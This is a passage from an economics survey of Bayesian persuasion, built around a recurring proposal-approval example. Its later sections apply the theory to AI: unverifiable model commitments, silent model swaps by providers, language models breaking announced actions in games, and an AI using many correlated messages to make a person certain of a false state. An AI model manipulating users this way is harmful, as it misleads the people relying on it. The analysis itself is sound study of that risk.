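The receiver in the table gets 0.7 whatever x is, but with three possible actions she can gain from a less credible sender. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment of 2 if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is bad, and a small investment of 1 otherwise. The head of state commissions a report from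 the central bank, which resists political interference from her with probability x.

With full commitment, the leader's best report leaves the firm either 75 percent or 25 percent sure that the economy is good. The firm invests 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it invests 1.5 on average. Its expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report.

When x is 2/3, that report would no longer persuade the firm to make the large investment, because the leader would claim good news whenever she could interfere. She therefore commissions a report that fully reveals the state. The firm then hears good news two-thirds of the time, including when she interferes, and good news leaves it exactly 75 percent sure that the state is good. It invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad. Its average investment falls to 1.33, and its profit rises to 0.33.

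The firm gains because the original report left out useful information. Bad news in that report left the firm 25 percent sure of a good economy, which was just enough for a small investment. To keep her good news believable, the less credible leader has to let the bank deliver news bad enough to stop investment altogether. The prosecutor can't make a similar concession, because his investigation already clears only defendants who are certainly innocent.

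The benefit is limited to a narrow range of x. For x of 3/4 or more, the leader can still get her full-commitment payoff. Between 2/3 and 3/4, the firm's profit is 1 − x. Below 2/3, even a perfect report cannot bring about the large investment, so the leader reveals nothing and the firm's profit returns to 0.25.

### A sender that dislikes deceiving

An aversion to deceiving the receiver can also substitute for commitment. In *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, Eilat and Neeman (2022) assume that the sender bears a cost proportional to the distance between the belief its message induces and the belief its expected message would have induced. This differs from a cost of lying because the sender can make a claim that the receiver already discounts without deceiving her.

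Let c be the sender's cost of moving the receiver's belief from 0 to 1, and suppose the receiver approves whenever her belief is at least 1/2. In the approval example, the sender still gets no approvals if c is below 1. When c is 1, the sender's gain from a false claim exactly equals its cost, so honesty is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the receiver approves 30 percent of proposals and always decides correctly.

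A stronger conscience helps the sender at the receiver's expense, because the receiver can now believe a sender who usually shades the truth. When c is 1.5, the favourable message in the sender's best equilibrium is right two-thirds of the time. The receiver approves 45 percent of proposals and decides correctly 85 percent of the time. Once c reaches 2, the sender can persuade as effectively as the prosecutor, and the receiver's accuracy falls back to 70 percent.

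### When the receiver can check only the totals

Outsiders often cannot see how a sender assigns grades but can see the grades themselves. For example, many universities publish their grade distributions, and rating agencies' scores are public. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a sender that can tamper with its messages as long as it sends each message as often as it promised. They call a disclosure rule credible if the sender cannot gain from such tampering.

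In their main example, 30 percent of a seller's used cars are good, and a buyer buys if a car is good with probability at least 1/2. The price is fixed. The seller gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. If the seller could commit, it would use the prosecutor's rule and pass 60 cars in every 100, 30 good and 30 bad. But if the buyer sees only the pass rate, the seller can fail the good cars and pass 30 more bad ones instead. It still sells 60 cars and also keeps the 30 good ones, so its payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5 per car.

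The seller would depart from any other informative rule too. The buyer's beliefs must average to 0.3, so if he bought after one message, there would have to be another after which he did not. The seller would then gain by swapping good cars that got the first message for bad cars that got the second. The buyer can work this out, so the seller sells nothing and gets 0.3 per car.

The result reverses for a school that gets a payoff of 2 when an employer hires a good student and 1 when it hires a weak one. Failing a good student to pass a weak one would lower the school's payoff, so its best rule under full commitment is also credible.

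The approval example lies exactly between these two cases. The sender gets 1 from any approval, so it neither gains nor loses by swapping a good proposal for a bad one. Lin and Liu prove that every disclosure rule is credible when the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action. The sender can therefore win its 60 percent even if the receiver can check only the pass rate.

But this conclusion is fragile. If approval of a bad proposal were worth 1.01 to the sender rather than 1, it would recommend bad proposals in place of good ones, and she would approve nothing. She would still approve 60 percent if the extra 0.01 came from good proposals instead. A shop's chatbot that earns a higher margin on inferior products is like the car seller, so publishing how often it recommends a purchase would not make its recommendations believable.

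*Persuasion for the long run* considers a sender that talks to one receiver after another, each of whom sees some record of the sender's past accuracy. If the record shows everything, the sender often has to accept punishments that lower its payoff in order to stay believable. If the record shows only coarse summary statistics, as on many websites, the sender can achieve the outcome of Bayesian persuasion without that loss.

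### Secret experiments can replace commitment

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a sender can reach the full-commitment payoff even when it does all its research in secret. In the paper's model, chance determines how many experiments the sender can run, and only the sender learns the number. It designs the experiments and sees the results in private. It then chooses which results to show the receiver, each with the design of the experiment that produced it, but it cannot forge results.

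In the approval example, suppose the sender is equally likely to be able to run one experiment or ten. It chooses a test that passes every good proposal and 12 percent of bad ones, repeats it as often as it can, and shows a single pass if it has one. Bad proposals get a pass 12 percent of the time with one try and 73 percent of the time with ten. The average is 3/7, which is the same as the prosecutor's figure.

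If the receiver took a pass on this test at face value, she would be 78 percent sure that the proposal is good. Because she allows for results she may not have seen, she is only 50 percent sure, which is just enough for her to approve. The sender again gets approval 60 percent of the time, and the receiver is again right 70 percent of the time. Her suspicion is accurate, but the sender has offset it by choosing a stricter test.

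The result requires two conditions. First, the sender must always be able to run at least one experiment. In the approval example, if the sender had no experiment 10 percent of the time, it would have to stay silent in those cases, the receiver would reject its proposal, and its approval rate would fall to 54 percent. Arieli and Stewart show that in some other cases a small chance of having no experiment does not lower the sender's payoff.

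Second, the receiver must have a "punishing action", one that she could justify by some belief and that the sender never prefers to the actions it is trying to bring about. This deters the sender from showing her an unexpected kind of result. When the sender's payoff depends only on her action, the sender's least favourite action always qualifies.

If the sender's preferences also depend on the state, the receiver may correctly take a result as evidence for one state even though at face value it points to the other. In one example of this, the sender has three experiments. It uses one to learn the state and the other two to run the same noisy test, then picks which noisy result to show.

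Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, object that the equilibrium concept used by Arieli and Stewart lets the receiver believe almost anything after unexpected evidence, even that a proposal is bad when she has seen proof that it is good. In their own model, they require the receiver to rule out any state that the evidence contradicts. The sender in this model runs one public experiment and can then run more in secret, much as a drug company can run further trials after approval.

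Under this stricter requirement, the sender may fall short of its full-commitment payoff. Suppose the sender gets 0, 2 or 3 depending on the receiver's action, and she chooses the action worth 2 to the sender when she believes the probability of the good state is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the public experiment leaves her belief at 1/3, the sender is tempted to run a conclusive test in secret and show her the result only if it is good. She knows this, so she treats the sender's silence as evidence of the bad state. If she knew how many experiments the sender could run, it could prove it was hiding nothing by running that many uninformative ones and showing her all the results.

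The prosecutor is never tempted in this way, because a defendant he clears is certainly innocent, and when he incriminates someone he already gets the conviction he wants. Dai and colleagues confirm that he can reach his full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium, however uncertain the judge is about the prosecutor's capacity for further research, so their objection does not overturn the approval example.

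With secret experiments, the approval example has another equilibrium, in which the receiver approves only if she sees conclusive proof. She is then always right, as with Escudé's conclusive certificate, instead of being right 70 percent of the time.

### How many real senders commit

Little is skeptical that models with commitment explain much real persuasion. Politicians in a close campaign, for instance, can hardly bind themselves not to exaggerate. The models have become very popular among theorists, and Google Scholar hits for "Bayesian persuasion" rose from almost none in 2012 to nearly as many as for "costly signaling" in 2021. But he finds that they have had far less effect on empirical research, and he considers their insights mainly technical.

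He adds that theorists should justify assuming that the sender's payoff has the shape that makes commitment useful. The models' most useful lesson, that a favourable message persuades less the more freely a sender uses it, also appears in models without commitment. A model showing that repeated dealings can imitate commitment does not establish that real senders persuade by committing.

Little allows for exceptions, such as a sender who commissions a study whose results the receiver is sure to see. Another is a partisan news outlet whose owners don't dictate every story but set general guidance, in effect deciding how often to slant bad news. He also grants that a small chance of breaking the commitment does little harm, since the sender can promise to lie a bit less, as in the tampering model.

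An AI developer is in some ways like the owner of a news outlet. The developer trains a model and writes its standing instructions but does not choose each answer.

### Whether an AI system can commit

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) treat deployment as commitment. Each developer in their model commits to a rule for continuing any conversation, which they liken to fixing a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and releasing it. Their results on competition between AI providers require this assumption. *Truthful AI Advisors* instead treats language-model advice as cheap talk because there is no rule that outsiders can verify. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) favours the commitment assumption, arguing that training on people's ratings makes a model's words a signal optimised for persuasion.

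Commitment in Bayesian persuasion requires that the sender cannot depart from its rule and that the receiver knows the rule. Fixing a model's weights can bind the developer to a rule without revealing it to users. Suppose a developer fixes the share b of bad proposals that its model will call good, and users cannot observe b. If they expected b to be 3/7 and trusted the model, the developer would do better to train it to call everything good. Users who understand this will reject every proposal, just as in cheap talk. Collina and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the user knows every provider's conversation rule. *The Compliance Gap* explains how a persuasive rule might arise, but not how users would learn what it is.

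A receiver could try to learn the model's rule by testing it on cases where she knows the truth. She would soon detect a rule that calls every bad proposal good. Smaller differences are harder to detect but still matter. If the model called 50 percent of bad proposals good instead of 43 percent, she should reject everything, but she would need to test nearly 200 bad proposals to tell the two rates apart with 95 percent confidence.

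The test is also useful only if she later consults the same model she tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model behind a name can change while the name stays the same. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for instance, has referred to a succession of versions. A provider could also change how a model recommends products without touching its weights, by changing the default system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose these prompts and usually do not document them.

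Some providers may not serve the model they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. *API-TAIL* studies a dishonest provider that, with some fixed probability, answers a request using a substitute model. The provider does this to save money, but the setup has the same structure as the tampering model, with x as the probability that the advertised model answers. Substitution is hardest to detect when it is rare. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found software-only checks unreliable against subtle substitutions.

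*Silent Updates* describes a better verification scheme, which labels each deployed version with a hash (a short code computed from its contents) so that an evaluator can confirm she is using the version she tested. The hash can prove that the weights are unchanged, but not how the model behaves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) models players who act through programs that their opponents can partly read. Greater transparency led to more cooperation in its experiments, but the paper acknowledges a large gap between its toy programs and large neural networks.

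A model also cannot commit simply by announcing its rule. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) instructs a language model to explain its signaling strategy, and the calculation that should convince her, to the person it is persuading. Unless she can check that explanation, it is also cheap talk. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models announce their actions in repeated games before choosing them. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated other players' announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk.

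*Truthful AI Advisors* therefore better describes the situation of ordinary users of a commercial chatbot. Collina and colleagues' assumption fits best where a provider keeps the model and its instructions fixed and someone users trust has measured how the model behaves.

Whether users would gain from such verification depends on what they believe without it. A receiver who would otherwise trust a promoter would approve everything and be right 30 percent of the time, so she has much to gain. A receiver who already rejects everything would gain nothing if verification let the sender commit to the prosecutor's rule, because she would start approving most proposals but be right no more often.

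## Theory: receivers who misread how messages are produced

A receiver can lose on average by listening if she is wrong about how messages are produced, for example if she mistakes a promoter for an honest adviser. The models described so far assume that she makes such mistakes. Other models show which mistakes a sender can talk her into, and which of her own errors make her harder to exploit.

### Adopting the interpretation that fits best

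A sender can mislead the receiver without giving her any new data, by proposing a way to interpret the data she already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) calls this "model persuasion". For example, presidential candidates who do badly in the Iowa caucuses tell donors that New Hampshire is the contest that matters.

An interpretation, in this theory, is a claim about how probable the data would be in each state. The receiver compares the interpretations she has heard and adopts the one under which the data she actually saw were most likely. Let h be the data and π_m(h | θ) the probability that interpretation m gives them in state θ. The fit of m is then

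Fit(m) = Σ π_m(h | θ) p(θ)

where the sum runs over all states and p is her prior. Once she has adopted m, she applies Bayes' rule as if m were true.

In their main example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she thought every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The entrepreneur's success rate has never changed, and an investor who assumes this gives the next startup a 57 percent chance of success. A persuader tells her that the success rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. This raises her estimate to 80 percent.

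The false account also fits the record better. This exact record has a probability of 1.7 percent if the success rate is constant and 8.3 percent if the rate changed after the second failure, so an investor who hears both accounts adopts the false one.

### Why a story can be too good to be true

The persuader cannot make her believe just anything, because an interpretation that moves her belief further must fit less well. Suppose that interpretation m raises her belief that a proposal is good from p to q. By Bayes' rule,

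q = π_m(h | good) × p / Fit(m)

Since π_m(h | good) is at most 1, the fit is at most p/q. Schwartzstein and Sunderam define the movement of a belief as the largest factor by which the probability of any state rises, which here is q/p. They prove that the best possible fit equals 1 divided by the movement. If the receiver's own interpretation has a fit of F, she adopts a rival interpretation only if it fits at least as well, so it cannot raise her belief above p/F.

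They illustrate this with a broker who wants a client to buy a fund that did well last year. The client believes that 20 percent of funds are good, and that good funds do well in 75 percent of years and bad ones in 25 percent. After last year's result, he is 43 percent sure that the fund is good, but he will buy only at 50 percent. If the broker claims that only good funds ever do well, her story implies that just 20 percent of funds had a good year. His own view implies 35 percent, which fits the fund's good year better, so he keeps his view. She does better by claiming that good funds always do well and that bad ones do so about 19 percent of the time. This story fits the data as well as his own view and raises his belief that the fund is good to 57 percent, so he buys. If he had thought that only 10 percent of funds were good, no story would have persuaded him.

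By the same reasoning, a sender can make a useful test harm the receiver in the approval example. If she sees the result of the test that passes 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones, and interprets it correctly, she is right 83 percent of the time. A fail has a probability of 0.59, so a sender can raise her belief that a failed proposal is good to at most 0.3/0.59, or 0.508, which is just enough for her to approve it. The sender tells her that reviewers always fail good proposals because they dislike originality, and that they fail only three in seven bad ones. The fit of this story is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, slightly higher than the 0.59 for the truth, and it leaves her 50 percent sure that a failed proposal is good. After a pass, she keeps the correct interpretation and approves. She therefore approves every proposal and is right 30 percent of the time.

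A slightly better test would have protected her. If it passed only 10 percent of bad proposals, a proposal would fail with probability 0.66, and no story could raise her belief after a fail above 0.45.

The receiver must also be willing to consider that failing is a good sign. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call a receiver "maximally open to persuasion" if she will entertain any interpretation, and they admit that this is unrealistic. If she insisted that a fail could not be good news, the sender could at most convince her that the test was worthless, and she would still reject the failed proposals.

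### When false interpretations win

A persuader can change the receiver's beliefs most when her own interpretation fits the data poorly, as it usually does when the data are largely random. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a thousand under the true account, but someone who has seen the sequence can offer an explanation under which it was certain to occur. More data can therefore make the receiver easier to mislead. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough data open to interpretation, a persuader can lead her to any belief that the unambiguous facts do not rule out. More unambiguous data make her harder to mislead.

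They apply the theory to the management book *Good to Great*, which studied 11 companies chosen because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years. The book's claim that these companies had changed in some lasting way fits the data it used about eight times better than the claim that their expected returns had stayed the same. In the nearly two decades after publication, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the book's claim fits 25 percent less well than the claim of constant expected returns. Data that arrive after someone tells a story are a fairer test of it, because nobody could have fitted the story to them.

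Persuaders also do better when they can speak to people separately. Suppose the broker has a second client, who thinks that 40 percent of funds are good and that 64 percent of all funds do well. The strongest story he will accept says that bad funds do well 40 percent of the time. The first client would accept that story too, but it would leave him only 38 percent sure that the fund is good, so he would not buy. The broker can win over only one of them with a newsletter, but she can win over both in private conversations, like those a chatbot has with its users.

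The theory assumes a rather trusting receiver. She does not come up with interpretations herself, and she does not discount a story even when the person telling it has a stake in her decision or made it up after seeing the data. Some distrust would help her in the approval example. If she required a sender's story to fit 5 percent better than her own, she would reject the story about reviewers who dislike originality. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that such distrust tends to make receivers less responsive to all data, including data that would have helped them.

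### Rival interpretations

In this theory, a second persuader with the opposite interest tends to make the data useless rather than expose a false story. The best-fitting interpretation of any result is that it was bound to happen whatever the state. This interpretation has a fit of 1 and leaves the receiver's belief at her prior. If one persuader has moved her belief away from the prior in its own favour, its opponent can always use this interpretation to move her back.

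Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when one persuader wants the receiver's belief to be as high as possible and another wants it as low as possible, the only equilibrium belief is the prior. After hearing both sides, the investor again thinks the next startup has an even chance. In the approval example, an opponent of the proposal would say that everything passes this test, and the receiver would reject proposals whether they passed or failed. The opponent keeps her accuracy from falling to 30 percent, but she also loses the benefit of the test, so her accuracy returns to 70 percent.

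Someone who wants the receiver to know the truth may have to tell her a false story that leads to the correct estimate. Suppose the investor will consider any interpretation of the record, and the correct estimate of the next startup's chance of success is 57 percent. A persuader who competes with the true account can raise her estimate to 99 percent. If his opponent will tell any story that leads to the correct estimate, he can raise it only to 76 percent. One such story fits the record 29 times better than the true account. An honest expert who insists on mentioning that some of the data are noise is therefore at a disadvantage.

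An honest source that controls the data can also protect the receiver through its choice of experiment. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) studies a researcher who designs an experiment to help the receiver decide well, and a biased narrator who then offers his own interpretation of the result. In the approval example, the researcher can run a perfect test. A fail then has a probability of 0.7, and the narrator can raise the receiver's belief after a fail to no more than 0.43.

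But if 40 percent of proposals were good, a perfect test would backfire. A fail would have a probability of 0.6, so the narrator could make the receiver up to 67 percent sure that a failed proposal was good. She would approve everything and be right 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a test. The researcher does better with a test that fails every bad proposal and half of the good ones. A fail now has a probability of 0.8, and the narrator's best story fits the result only as well as the truth does. Jain assumes that the receiver sides with the researcher in a tie, so she rejects the failed proposals and is right 80 percent of the time.

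Jain proves that a well-designed experiment never leaves the receiver worse off than no experiment, provided she judges the researcher's and the narrator's accounts by the same standard. If she trusts the researcher less than the narrator, every experiment may harm her.

The sender may also both produce the data and explain them. *The Design and Interpretation of Information* finds that such a sender produces better information than in Bayesian persuasion but distorts how the receiver reads it. Either effect can be larger, so a receiver who is open to the sender's interpretations sometimes gains from that openness, and the sender gains too. In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen consider a sender that influences how the receiver understands messages. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe the sender in that model as choosing the "dictionary"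 the receiver uses to read the messages, and say that it can sometimes get whatever action it wants.

### Interpretations supplied before the data

A persuader who explains away a result only after seeing it may look dishonest. *Tailored Stories* (Aina 2024) shows that he can achieve much of the same effect by offering several incompatible interpretations in advance, because the receiver later adopts whichever fits the result best. In the paper's leading example, a politician tells voters before an election both that the system is fair and that it is rigged. A voter who expects him to win a fair vote finds it more plausible that the system is fair if he is declared the winner and that it is rigged if he is declared the loser, so either result strengthens her belief that he is the rightful winner.

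This could not happen if she kept to a single interpretation, because her possible posteriors would have to average to her prior. They don't have to here, because she changes her interpretation depending on the result.

Suppose that the receiver in the approval example has no idea how an upcoming test works. The sender tells her two stories. In one, every good proposal passes, along with three in seven bad ones. In the other, every good proposal fails, along with three in seven bad ones. If the proposal passes, the first story has a fit of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so she adopts the first and is 50 percent sure that the proposal is good. If it fails, she adopts the second and is again 50 percent sure. She therefore approves every proposal, and the sender can tell both stories without seeing the result.

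There is a limit on what the sender can achieve in this way. Take any one of its stories. The probabilities that this story gives to all the possible results add up to 1. After each result, the story she adopts fits at least as well as this one, so the fits of the adopted stories add up to at least 1. But a story that raises her belief from p to q has a fit of at most p/q. To bring her to a belief of q after every one of n possible results, the sender therefore needs

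n × p/q ≥ 1

Aina proves that a more general version of this condition, which allows a different belief after each result, is both necessary and sufficient. With a prior of 0.3 and two possible results, the sender can raise the receiver's belief to as much as 0.6 whichever result occurs. With a prior of 0.2, the sender can raise it only to 0.4, and she would not approve. If the test had three possible results, the sender could reach 0.6 again. A detailed report is therefore easier to explain away in advance than a simple pass or fail.

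A receiver is hardest to manipulate when she starts out nearly certain. If she thinks two states are equally likely, a sender can lead her to any belief after each of two results. Aina also finds that the limit disappears if the sender can persuade her that some further result is possible when it never occurs. The sender's stories can then differ by any amount on how often that result occurs, because she never gets the chance to check.

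### Many copies of one message

Receivers can also go wrong when they understand each message but not how the messages are related. Someone who reads the same claim in several places may treat each appearance as separate evidence, even though they all came from one source. Economists call this correlation neglect. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study a sender who can send many messages to a receiver who knows how accurate each one is but wrongly treats them as independent.

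In the approval example, suppose a test passes every good proposal and a share b of bad ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by 1/b. If the receiver sees m reports of the same pass and takes them for m separate tests, she multiplies the odds by 1/b each time. The odds start at 3 to 7, and she approves once they are even. The sender can therefore choose b so that

(3/7) × (1/b)^m = 1, which gives b = (3/7)^(1/m)

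With 18 copies, b is about 0.954, and the test is almost uninformative because it passes 96.8 percent of all proposals. A fail proves that the proposal is bad, but a pass raises a rational person's belief that it is good only from 0.30 to 0.31. The receiver treats the 18 reports of a pass as independent, so her belief rises to 0.5 and she approves.

| Copies of the result | Share of bad proposals that pass | Correct belief after a pass | Approvals | Correct decisions |
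|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 0.40 | 76% | 54% |
| 5 | 84% | 0.34 | 89% | 41% |
| 18 | 95% | 0.31 | 97% | 33% |

The first row is the prosecutor's investigation. One extra copy is enough to leave her well below the 70 percent she would get by ignoring everything. Fact-checking the reports would not help, since each describes a real result accurately. She needs to know that they share a source, because she would then count the result once and reject the proposal.

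Copying works for a sender that wants the same action in every state. Levy and colleagues prove a stronger result for a sender that can also make its messages disagree. The sender can choose any belief for each state and bring the receiver arbitrarily close to that belief, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of messages grows. The chosen belief can even be the opposite of the truth.

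Suppose, for example, that the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each of three sources names the correct state two-thirds of the time. When the state is 1, the sender has all three sources name 1 half of the time. Otherwise, one source, chosen at random, names 1 and the other two name 0. The sender does the reverse when the state is 0. Each source is still right two-thirds of the time, as the receiver believes. When two sources name 0 and one names 1, she cancels one 0 against the 1 and ends up two-thirds sure that the state is 0, although it is 1. The sender fools her half of the time, compared with a third of the time with only one source. With ten sources that are each right 60 percent of the time, it fools her two-thirds of the time.

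A receiver who knew of this arrangement would never be wrong. Whenever the three sources disagreed, she would know that the majority was wrong.

Levy and colleagues call their result a worst case. Their sender commits to its whole scheme and can send any number of messages, and the receiver never suspects that the messages are connected. But the approval example doesn't require clever arrangements or many messages. A system that can write in many voices at almost no cost could produce 18 reviews of one test, and the receiver would have to find out where each came from.

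### Errors that protect the receiver

Some departures from Bayes' rule, such as slow updating, make a receiver better off. In the model by Pan and colleagues, the receiver moves only a fraction α of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. Listening still cannot hurt her on average, because if the discounted evidence is enough to change her decision, the full evidence supports that change even more strongly.

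In the approval example, the receiver judges proposals much more accurately if she is slow to believe. When α is one half, the sender's best signal wins approval for only 43 percent of proposals, and she is right 87 percent of the time instead of 70. Her accuracy keeps rising as α falls, until only conclusive evidence can persuade her. Below that level of α, nothing persuades her, and her accuracy returns to 70 percent.

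The opposite error would make her decisions worse. If she moved twice as far from her prior as the evidence justified, she would approve once a rational person was 40 percent sure. The sender would get approval for 75 percent of proposals, and her decisions would be right only 55 percent of the time.

A sender's misjudgment can hurt a slow receiver as well as help her. In an example with three actions, Pan and colleagues compare a sender that knows α with one that assumes the receiver is rational. When α is 0.2, her expected payoff is 1/3 with the sender that knows α and 0 with the other, whose evidence is too weak to change her action. When α is 1/3, her expected payoff is 0.25 with the sender that knows α and 0.3 with the other.

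De Clippel and Zhang show how to find the sender's best signal for a large class of such errors, namely those in which the receiver's belief depends only on her prior and the correct posterior. The sender can use the same graph as in Bayesian persuasion, except that for each correct posterior it plots its payoff from the action the receiver takes under her distorted belief. Leaving aside rules that turn different correct posteriors into the same belief, they find that no other rule is always easier or always harder to exploit than Bayes' rule. In one of their applications, a buyer who processes information with a bias against the product may do better on average than an unbiased one. Their class excludes correlation neglect, because the receiver's belief then depends on how many messages carried the evidence.

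Slow updating may not protect a receiver throughout a long conversation. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that a sender gains nothing by releasing information to a Bayesian in stages, but often gains by doing so with a biased receiver. Suppose α is 0.2 in the approval example. Conclusive proof that a proposal is good raises the receiver's belief from 0.3 to only 0.44, so she rejects it. If she then sees a second conclusive proof and updates from her new belief, she reaches 0.55 and approves. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) identifies the updating rules under which releasing information in stages never makes a difference. Under mild conditions, these are the "divisible" rules, which lead to the same belief whether the receiver takes in the evidence at once or in parts.

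A receiver may also benefit from an oversimplified view of the world. In *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2025) describe a company that wants to continue a project only if it is profitable, and a consultant who wants it to continue only if it is sustainable. The project is profitable with probability 0.3 and sustainable with probability 0.35. It is both with probability 0.15, which is higher than if the two were independent.

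If the company knows all this, the consultant recommends every sustainable project and a third of those that are profitable but unsustainable. The company is then exactly 50 percent sure that a recommended project is profitable, and it makes the right decision 70 percent of the time, no more often than without a consultant. If the company instead thinks that profitability and sustainability are unrelated, it underestimates how often sustainable projects make money. To make her recommendation convincing, the consultant then has to recommend 72 percent of the profitable but unsustainable projects. The company now makes the right decision 76 percent of the time, while the consultant gets the decision she wants 89 percent of the time instead of 95.

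Senkov and Kerman prove that the company gains from its simple view exactly when that view makes it underestimate how often its interests agree with the consultant's, and that it would lose if it overestimated their agreement. Whether an error protects the receiver therefore depends on its direction, which she can hardly choose if she is unaware of the error.

### Noisy choices and dislike of uncertainty

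Other receivers form correct beliefs but do not always act on them as the standard model assumes. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, consider a receiver who sometimes picks the worse action, and does so more often when the two are nearly equal. In the approval example, their formula gives the probability that she approves at belief q as

1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − 2q)))

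When β is 0, the receiver chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the better action. At a belief of exactly 1/2, she approves only half of the time, whatever β is, so the sender does better to provide stronger evidence that raises her belief above 1/2.

| β | Belief the sender aims for | Approvals | Correct decisions | Correct decisions without a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
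| 5 | 0.68 | 38% | 83% | 65% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 50% | 78% | 70% |
| No mistakes | 0.50 | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Feng and colleagues prove that, when the sender cares only about the receiver's action, its best signal reveals less to a more rational receiver. The sender has to tell a receiver more if she makes more mistakes, so the receiver who makes the most mistakes decides best. If the sender cares only about her action but does not know how rational she is (β), it can design its signal for a perfectly rational receiver and still get at least half of what it could get by knowing β. If its payoff also depends on the state, no signal guarantees it any fixed share of that amount.

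A receiver who dislikes uncertainty itself can be persuaded every time, even though she would refuse if she heard nothing. Suppose a customer joins a queue only if her expected wait plus 1.5 times its standard deviation is at most 42 minutes. The wait is equally likely to be 20 or 40 minutes, so its mean is 30 and its standard deviation is 10. The total is 45, so she leaves. If the operator tells her the exact wait, the standard deviation is zero, and she joins whether the wait is 20 or 40 minutes.

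*Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) gives an example in which the sender achieves the same result while hiding bad news. There are four equally likely states. The receiver acts only if she is at least two-thirds sure of one particular state among the first three, and she does not want to act in the fourth. The sender names the true state when it is one of the first three. In the fourth, it names one of those three at random. The receiver is then always 75 percent sure of the named state, so she always acts.

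A receiver who maximises an expected payoff cannot be persuaded to act after every possible message if she would refuse to act without one. If acting were worthwhile after every message, it would also be worthwhile on average before she heard any. This limit on the sender's power does not apply to receivers who dislike uncertainty, although they may be content with the outcome by their own standards.

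### What happens when an AI changes more than beliefs

Bayesian persuasion suggests a way to get full information from an AI. A sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's belief reveals everything it knows. Developers choose what an AI is rewarded for, so they could try to give it a convex payoff.

One objection is that a capable AI might influence a person in ways other than prompting her to update by Bayes' rule, and then the shape of its payoff no longer guarantees that it will tell her the truth. Suppose the AI's reward rises with her certainty, whichever state she is certain of. It has to tell a Bayesian the truth to make her certain. But if she neglects the correlation between messages, the AI can make her nearly certain of any state by sending enough messages, and it has no reason to prefer the true one.

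The theory also requires a complete list of possible states before the conversation starts. Someone could list the relevant facts, such as last quarter's sales, for a narrow question like how much a company's share price will rise next week, but nobody could do this for most questions on which people would want a very capable AI's help. It may be equally hard to write down a payoff that rewards the AI for giving people useful beliefs, because the AI's designers would already have to know which beliefs are useful.

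Even when a developer has a list of the possible states, the shape of the payoff may not be the main difficulty. The developer can penalise the AI for refusing to say which state is true, but it is harder to make sure that the answer is honest. Bayesian persuasion leaves out this part of the problem by assuming that the sender cannot falsify a result.

Nearly all of these models also keep the receiver's preferences fixed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam let a persuader change how the receiver interprets the data, but not her prior or what each outcome is worth to her. Their trade-off between fit and movement depends on these restrictions, because a persuader who could propose any prior along with any interpretation could lead her to any belief. They mention that others, such as Becker and Murphy (1993), have studied persuasion that acts on preferences directly.

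A change in preferences can have the same effect on a receiver's decisions as a large change in belief. Suppose a sender convinces the receiver in the approval example that approving a good proposal is worth 3 to her, while rejecting a bad one is still worth 1. She still believes that the proposal is good with probability 0.3, but she now expects 0.9 from approving and 0.7 from rejecting, so she approves everything. Her expected payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.3 under her old preferences but rises from 0.7 to 0.9 under her new ones. The models provide no basis for choosing between these measures, and a survey that asks only how far people agree with a proposal cannot distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in preferences.

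## Theory: binding decision rules and competing senders

The prosecutor's test leaves the receiver no better off than if she had acted on her prior, because the sender knows that she will approve as soon as her belief reaches 1/2. She can do better if she binds herself to a stricter rule before the sender designs the test. She may also do better if senders with different aims compete to inform her.

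### A higher standard of proof

Suppose the receiver in the approval example announces that she will approve only if she is at least t sure that the proposal is good, where t is above 1/2, and that she cannot go back on this. As the prosecutor does with a stricter judge, the sender then aims for a belief of exactly t and wins approval for a share 0.3/t of all proposals. The receiver's only mistakes are the bad ones among them, so her share of correct decisions is

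1 − 0.3(1 − t)/t

| Belief she requires | Approvals | Bad share of approved proposals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 25% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 10% | 97% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 100% |

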